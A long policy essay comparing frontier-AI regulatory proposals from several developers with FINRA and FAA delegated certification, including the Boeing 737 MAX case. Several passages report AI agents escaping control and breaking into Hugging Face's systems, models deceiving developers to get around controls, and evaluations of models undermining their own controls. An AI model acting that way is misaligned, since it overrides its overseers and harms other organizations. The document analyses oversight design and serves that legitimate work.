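FARO keeps FINRA's general outline, a private regulator overseen by a public agency, but leaves out most of the procedure that protects members and the public. Congress could fill these gaps by copying the Maloney Act. SAFA is closer to the organization investment bankers had before 1938. That organization led to a statute, so SAFA could be a useful first step, but only if Congress then passes one for AI.

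FINRA's funding would also be hard to copy. Its 3,200 members pay according to a formula, so it can offend almost any one of them without endangering its budget. If FARO had five members that paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the budget and would be hard to replace. That would give each company great influence over the regulator, even if all five were legally required to pay.

### A few firms and unprecedented models

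FINRA mostly looks for misconduct that regulators have known about for decades, such as theft, unsuitable advice and trading on inside information. Everyone agrees that a broker who takes a customer's money has broken a rule, so the examiner's job is to find out whether he took it. But it is hard to find out what a new frontier model can do, and experts may disagree about which capabilities would be too dangerous.

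The number of firms matters for the same reason. Rule 4111 works because FINRA can compare each firm with many others of its size and identify those with unusually bad records. A regulator could not make that comparison among a handful of laboratories, which may all share the same weakness. FINRA can also learn from thousands of small failures, while the developers' proposals address disasters that have not yet happened and that restitution could not repair.

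Some of FINRA's procedures would be awkward in an industry as small as frontier AI. FINRA puts people from member firms on its hearing panels, where their experience helps. In AI, nearly every qualified panelist would work for a competitor of the accused company, and the evidence might include that company's most valuable secrets. Nguyen and colleagues add that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. Expulsion would also be harder to use. FINRA can remove a small broker without disturbing the market, but a regulator that expelled a leading laboratory would cut off millions of users and perhaps parts of the government, so it might hesitate even when it had good reason to act.

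The comparison works better for the routine part of AI oversight. A regulator could check whether a laboratory had carried out the tests it promised, reported an incident on time, protected its model weights and told the truth to its auditor. These are questions about a company's conduct, like those a FINRA examiner asks. FINRA also does some checks in advance. It must approve a new firm before the firm opens, and it administered more than 322,000 qualification exams in 2025, but a broker's exam tests knowledge of settled rules. FINRA's experience therefore best supports Google's procedural audits. It is much less useful for the test Hassabis wants, in which the regulator would have to decide before release what a new model might do, whoever used it.

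## Developers' proposals for a public agency

FINRA depends on a public agency that can overrule it. Some developers have asked for a public agency to oversee them directly, but they disagree about whether it should be able to stop a model.

### From licenses to a testing office

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license any AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a company that broke the agency's safety standards. It would test models for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check that companies complied.

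Nine days later Microsoft published its blueprint, *Governing AI*. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarize it, a new regulator would license models for deployment and data centers for training. Developers would announce large training runs in advance, and licensing would include outside testing. Operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that misbehaved.

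A company that needs a license has to wait for the regulator's approval, which gives the regulator considerable power. But an office as small as CAISI could delay safe models along with dangerous ones for lack of staff to review them.

OpenAI has since retreated from licensing. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI now wants the government to build up CAISI as its central testing body but, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, the company does not say whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Lehane has also called for a federal regulatory body, so OpenAI's position may still be changing.

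OpenAI proposes that, until Congress acts, every state require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" because the state laws would lead to a national standard. The federal government would keep national security and highly technical reviews, while states would lead on child safety, energy and education.

Microsoft's current position is less clear. Pielemeier and colleagues still treat the company's 2023 blueprint as its main policy statement, but TechCentral reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's very different plan in July 2026. Google prefers FARO, under which companies certify their own models. Of the developers, Anthropic therefore has the most detailed current proposal for a public agency that could keep a model off the market.

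### Anthropic's framework

Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic feared binding rules would miss the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take or how to test for them. The company supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose their safety practices. Amodei came to favor binding rules after Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he considers proof that AI can threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. On June 10, 2026, he proposed regulating frontier models like airplanes, through an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The government would block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards.

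Anthropic (2026) set out the details the same month in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of Google's suggested threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial conditions would exempt universities and most startups, but also any company below those limits that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities as the cost of training falls. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic does not name the agency or say whether Congress should create a new one.

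Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model and, every six months, an assessment of the risk that remained after their safeguards. Anthropic says the assessment should allow an outsider to reach roughly the same conclusion about the overall risk as someone who had seen all the company's information. Developers would also certify to the agency each year that they had followed their own framework, and would face civil penalties for materially misrepresenting the facts.

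Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to begin hiring an independent evaluator at regular intervals. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's assessment of the level of risk and whether the company had removed too much from the public version. The auditors in Google's proposal would instead report confidentially.

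Anthropic calls a developer's search for a lenient evaluator "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Economists have tested random assignment with pollution auditors in India. But Anthropic presents it only as a possibility, so Congress could follow the rest of the framework and still let developers choose their evaluators.

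### When the agency could block a model

Anthropic is least definite about the power to block a model. It offers legislators a set of options and says that they could begin with a lighter approach. In the main option, the agency could act if it found any of four violations:

1. The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
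3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The company's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could fine the company or stop it from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

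Anthropic's proposal is weaker than the FAA comparison suggests. The FAA must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Anthropic would require evaluations "regularly" but not before every release, so a developer could release a model before any outsider had reviewed it. The November essay discussed below also proposes mandatory tests but does not clearly make them a condition of every release.

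Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. Congress could require it to go to court for every remedy, with a faster procedure or a temporary order when a catastrophe seemed imminent. Congress could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, give developers a quick appeal, and forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

The last restriction would make the power difficult to abuse, but could also prevent the agency from acting when it was right. Suppose government scientists found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the company and its evaluator disagreed. The agency could act only if it could show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had lacked time or access, so the evaluator would in effect make the most important decision. If Congress adopts this restriction, it should also require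 that evaluators be assigned at random, or let the agency commission a second evaluation.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and state law

A developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the agency, the same as in California. The period would start when the company discovered the incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred. Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights or malicious tampering with them, harm from one of the catastrophic risks, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

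OpenAI might not have had to report July's break-in at Hugging Face under this definition. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei has called the economic damage minimal. The duty to report might depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely escaped. A better rule would cover any unauthorized entry into another organization's systems, however little damage it did. Even then, the public might not learn of the reports, because Anthropic's proposal would exempt them from public-records laws.

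Employees and contractors could help fill this gap. Anthropic's proposal would require companies to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns. It would also ban contracts that restrict good-faith reports to the authorities, and retaliation against people who make them. OpenAI also supports industry-wide protection for whistleblowers. These protections matter because the agency's four grounds for action depend mostly on documents, and an employee may be the only person who can tell the agency that a document is misleading.

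Anthropic opposes federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic says, the federal law should displace state rules only on the subjects it covers, such as catastrophic-risk tests. A company that complied with the federal law could still be sued under state law. This is a concession, because developers usually want one national rule and protection from liability in return for accepting it. It also matters in practice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

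### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An evaluator who visits twice a year depends heavily on what the company chooses to show. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports, for example, that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR spent six days at OpenAI in total and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand.

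In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

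On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may publicly state whether it thinks the removals were justified.

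METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

An earlier METR project gives some idea of what such access can produce. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, an awkward finding for a company that was calling for a slowdown and preparing to go public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a cofounder, Sam McCandlish, who wrote that Anthropic "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details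 could help others go faster. The project was separate from the embedded team, so it does not show how the new publication terms work.

OpenAI's version, announced on November 16, is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

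Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, reports that Apollo is allowed to speak with staff whom OpenAI selects and that Transluce will see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would discourage the kind of employee that whistleblower rules are meant to protect.

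OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of the access is substantial, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo also won the right to publicly describe the limits it worked under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since assessors need permission to speak with other employees and most employees do not. He later wrote, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised.

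Both programs also have a weakness that bank supervision does not. METR and the others work under agreements with the companies they examine, whereas a bank examiner is a public official whom the bank cannot dismiss. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

The September essay also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that companies should "voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation moved ahead. This has so far led to the work on SAFA and the White House Accord. The companies have not announced a joint limit on the pace of development, and the subscribers' antitrust suit gives them a reason to be careful about agreeing to one.

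### What Anthropic added in November

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered "an early outline" of a law that goes well beyond the June framework. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they began to train it, when they began to use it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, under "a well-defined administrative process". The power to block training and internal use is an important addition, because the June remedies dealt only with deployment.

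Amodei also wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The agency could extend the wait, and could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

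Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on its own models. It has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps are a burden on the company, but it can end them whenever it likes. Amodei likewise writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

His position on state law has hardened too. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

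### Meta's alternative

Mark Zuckerberg opposes government review of models before release. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he argues in *The Future Is for Everyone* that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. He proposes that AI companies instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

This could let officials learn about a new ability months earlier than a review just before release would, giving them time to repair vulnerable software or warn hospitals. The company's staff would also help an agency that could not afford to hire them. But training continues after the government receives its copy, so a test of the unfinished model may miss what the finished one can do. The company's employees would also be helping the government judge their own employer's work.

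The more basic difficulty is that after a bad result, in the plan as Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, officials could warn Meta about a dangerous model but would have no new power to delay it. Zuckerberg does not mention outside audits and says little about public reports, but he calls for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents, which none of the other four companies explicitly does. The plan could make the government better informed, and it could be combined with a power to block releases, but Meta offers it as a replacement for that power.

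### Would Anthropic's law raise its rivals' costs?

When Amodei published the June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that increases its own costs if the rule increases its competitors' costs by more. For example, a $50 million compliance program would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $500 million.

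Anthropic's financial thresholds are partly an answer to this problem, since they exempt smaller companies. But according to an analysis in Lawfare, startups dispute whether similar thresholds in state laws spare them the costs. The thresholds also don't help larger competitors. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring both would cost it little, while a company such as Meta might have to build much of the system from scratch.

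Some provisions also protect Anthropic's business. Companies would share information about distillation, which is training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to developers with weaker safeguards, but it also lets competitors catch up cheaply. Congress should ask for evidence of the danger before turning a commercial complaint into a safety rule.

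In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha defends Amodei by pointing out that he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is decent evidence that Amodei did not invent them to protect a lead. It is weaker evidence about the law's effects, because a sincere proposal can still keep competitors out. Other features of the proposal also count against the accusation. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, states could still impose stricter rules, and compliance would not protect Anthropic from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would probably have asked for a ban on stricter state rules and for legal immunity if it complied.

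The November waiting period is harder to judge. It would slow the company with the strongest model, which could give others time to catch up. But if every company had to wait after each large improvement, the leader might keep its lead. The effect would depend on whether the agency compared a new model with the company's own previous model or with the best model in the industry, which the published summaries do not specify.

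### Could an agency under the president be independent?

In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, takes this as a warning about any federal regulator. Like Thomas, he is concerned that the president could dismiss whoever ran the agency.

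Under the Supreme Court's earlier ruling in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), Congress could bar the president from dismissing FTC commissioners except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave similar protection to the heads of other agencies. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court refused to allow such protection for an agency with a single director.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. Lower courts ordered the government to reinstate her, but the Supreme Court ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. Congress could still require an AI commission to have fixed terms and members from both parties, but it could not count on either requirement to stop a president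 from replacing commissioners.

Gadinis is right that an agency designed on the old model would not be independent, but the president already has power over frontier models without one. Two days after Amodei published his June essay, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TechCentral reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and showed that less capable models from competitors could do the same thing. If that was true, the rule in Anthropic's framework about treating equally capable models alike would have given the company a strong case in court. A law that listed the grounds for government action and allowed a quick appeal would therefore restrain a president more than the present arrangement does, if Congress also barred the government from using export controls to get around it.

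These safeguards work much better against an agency that does too much than against one that does too little. Under Anthropic's main option, the agency "may" act on an evaluator's finding but does not have to. A president who wanted a favored company to release its model could tell the agency to do nothing, and courts rarely interfere with such a decision. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used for lethal injections, and the Supreme Court held that an agency's refusal to enforce the law is generally not open to review. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the agency to respond publicly to every serious finding within a set time, or by making a release wait for a satisfactory evaluation. State law and private lawsuits, which Amodei defends, also help because the president cannot dismiss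 a state attorney general or a judge.

Gadinis instead proposes that an independent private board write the safety standards and outside auditors check compliance, as in accounting. The body that wrote international accounting standards began as a professional club. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to their firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had the power to veto appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

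This would keep the president out of the technical rules, and the board would be more independent than SAFA, at least as the press has described SAFA. But accounting standards bind companies because governments require them, and by Gadinis's own account the club reformed only after the SEC refused to recognize its rules. The president can now remove the SEC's commissioners at will, too. An AI standards board would still need some public authority to enforce its standards and to stop a model that failed them.

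## Aviation: certification delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on which Anthropic modeled its proposed agency, lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the safety checking on its behalf. Flying in the United States became extremely safe under this arrangement, but the arrangement failed to catch a dangerous flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

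### From design to delivery

A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves a design. The company and the FAA agree on the "certification basis", the list of regulations that the design must meet. These are normally the regulations in force on the date of the application, but the FAA can add special conditions for features they don't cover. The company then proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement, by calculation, laboratory test, simulator or flight, and does most of this work itself. When the results look good enough, the FAA authorizes official test flights. The FAA issues the type certificate once it, or someone acting for it, has found that the design meets every regulation on the list. The process can take five years for a large airliner.

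The rules require more severe failures to be rarer. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "hazardous" failure, one grade less severe, may happen about once in ten million hours. Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the odds of a failure from the known failure rates of the airliner's parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and nothing makes them fail together, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

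Two more certificates cover manufacturing. A production certificate shows that a factory can repeatedly build aircraft that match the approved design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. After delivery, manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures to the FAA, which can order repairs or ground every aircraft of the type.

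A company that modifies an approved aircraft design must show only that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, meet current requirements. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a design the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing also won an exception that let it leave out a modern system for sorting cockpit warnings by urgency, which all its other airliner families have.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

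Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. The FAA used to appoint individual company engineers, who dealt with the agency directly. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it authorizes a unit inside the company, and Boeing chose the members of its unit. Boeing employs and pays these people, although in law they represent the FAA, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* on the travel blog View from the Wing. Boeing's ordinary engineers supply the data, the unit decides whether the data show compliance, and the FAA supervises the unit.

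A member of the unit who refuses to approve a design may therefore delay a project that her employer wants to finish. The company sets her salary, and the FAA may never hear about the dispute.

The best evidence on how the unit worked comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated. Boeing's procedures required members of the unit to try to resolve any difficulty inside it first. They could contact FAA engineers on narrow technical questions but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. OpenAI's rule on Apollo's contact with unapproved employees has the same weakness.

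The case for delegation is that the manufacturer has most of the expertise. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing at least 40,000 engineers of all kinds. Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved.

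### The software that pushed the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the new aircraft handle like the older ones. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

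Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the MAX feel familiar to 737 pilots. Airlines wanted to avoid retraining those pilots in simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers. Flight tests then showed that the plane handled poorly at low speed near a stall, when the wings lose lift. In March 2016 the company extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before.

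Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that a pilot would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time the stabilizer would move just over one degree, which a pilot could overcome. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting it. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The final version of MCAS could complete its full movement in ten seconds.

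A second assumption concerned how often the aircraft would be flying in a certain part of its range. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of the software as hazardous, so it had to show odds of no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the chance of a system failure by one in a thousand, its figure for how often the aircraft would be in that part of its range. A system failure with odds of one in 10,000 would then be acceptable. The reviewers thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, and that using it in this calculation was not standard practice. A faulty sensor could also activate the software during an ordinary climb after takeoff, as happened in both crashes.

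### What the FAA did and did not know

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. A Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority accepted the plan. In 2015 another such employee asked whether a single sensor failure could set off the software. In 2016 one raised concerns about false sensor data and repeated activation but did not tell the FAA. Four employees with delegated authority knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. Not all of these failures to report broke FAA rules, which suggests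 that the rules required too little reporting.

Hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove the software from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish that Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

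Courthouse News reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA staff involved in the test flights knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) says that Boeing had never submitted certification documents on the modifications. The FAA had first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated them to Boeing's unit, losing a chance to discover the change itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

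### Two crashes in five months

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX with a newly fitted faulty sensor flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

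The FAA responded on November 7 with an emergency directive on how pilots should handle a runaway stabilizer. In a December risk analysis, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on March 13.

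House Republicans called the committee's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international reviewers, who had no stake in American party politics, found many of the same failures in supervision. The inspector general's later audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that the FAA had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. This is consistent with the criticism, because a company can follow a process and still miss a danger. The same could happen under Google's procedural audits.

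The House committee blamed "regulatory capture", an accusation with better support here than in the case of CAISI. FAA managers had repeatedly overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft FAA survey, 43 percent of responding employees thought the agency delegated too much. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 percent of responding employees with delegated authority perceived "undue pressure". The managers may sometimes have been right on the engineering, so the overruled experts don't prove capture on their own. But the 2013 plan shows that Boeing intended to reduce scrutiny. This would still be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms, because the international reviewers counted one passenger death on American airlines in more than ten years, a record that nobody would expect without a regulator.

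### The reforms and the missing bolts

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several things that had gone wrong with the MAX. Boeing still selects the members of its unit, but the FAA must now approve each new one. The law makes it illegal to interfere with the members' work and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including about software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before delegating findings on a critical new feature, the FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

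The MAX returned to service in November 2020 with software that compares both sensors. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that, during the plane's recertification, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The 2020 law also required an expert panel on safety culture, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's executives and its other employees had very different views of how well the safety culture worked. Boeing had changed its reporting lines to give managers fewer chances to punish members of the unit, but managers could still punish them through salaries and furloughs. This power over the unit's members is a basic weakness of delegation, and more training is unlikely to fix it.

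In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers had removed the panel during production and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA had issued the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself since November 2019, so a government inspector had presumably approved this one. Moving final approval from Boeing to the FAA was not enough to catch an earlier mistake hidden behind the cabin wall.

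The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 the agency sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations, according to AM 590 The Answer's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. By July 2026 the cap had risen to 47 (Werner, 2026, *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*).

Boeing has regained most of the power it lost. The inspector general criticized a 2023 attempt to restore it because the FAA had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. The FAA had better evidence for the next attempt. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) reported that their quality findings were comparable over eight months. Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has issued all these certificates for the MAX and the 787. The FAA continues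 its inspections and audits, and in May 2025 it renewed the unit's wider authority for three years. The FAA decides separately whether to approve new designs, and on August 3, Boeing (2026) announced that the agency had certified the 737-7, another version of the MAX.

The alternating weeks were a sensible experiment, because the FAA compared its own work with Boeing's under similar conditions. The comparison can show that Boeing's inspectors were as good as the government's at checking finished aircraft, but not that either group would notice a dangerous assumption in a new design.

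### Learning from accidents and near misses

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the FAA, has the final word on what caused a crash. It investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot write a rule or ground an aircraft. A regulator that investigated its own failures would be tempted to play them down. In 2025 the NTSB blamed the Alaska Airlines accident mainly on Boeing's poor training and supervision of factory workers, and also criticized the FAA's oversight.

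The NTSB can compel a company to produce evidence. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts to help establish the facts, but the board decides the cause. Plaintiffs cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The FAA must answer each of the board's recommendations within 90 days but can reject it. The board is not fully protected from politics, since President Trump dismissed its vice chair in May 2025.

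Frontier AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's consent. An AI safety board with the NTSB's powers could demand the logs and interview any employee. It would not need to license models, so Congress could create one before deciding whether the government should be able to block a release.

The aviation industry also reports accidents that almost happened. In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting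 the reports.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics still send their reports to NASA, which removes names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

AI laboratories have a similar problem, because a developer has little reason to publicize its own near misses. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025): standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a center that passes each report to every developer it may concern. Anthropic's proposed incident reports would go to the regulator, but a neutral body like NASA might hear about more near misses, especially from employees. However, there are so few frontier laboratories that removing names from a report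 may not conceal which company was involved.

### What frontier models have and lack

Even Boeing's arrangement is stricter than the self-certification in Google's plan for FARO. Boeing's unit applies public regulations instead of a framework the company wrote, and the FAA can take back any part of the work, as it did for almost six years with the MAX certificates.

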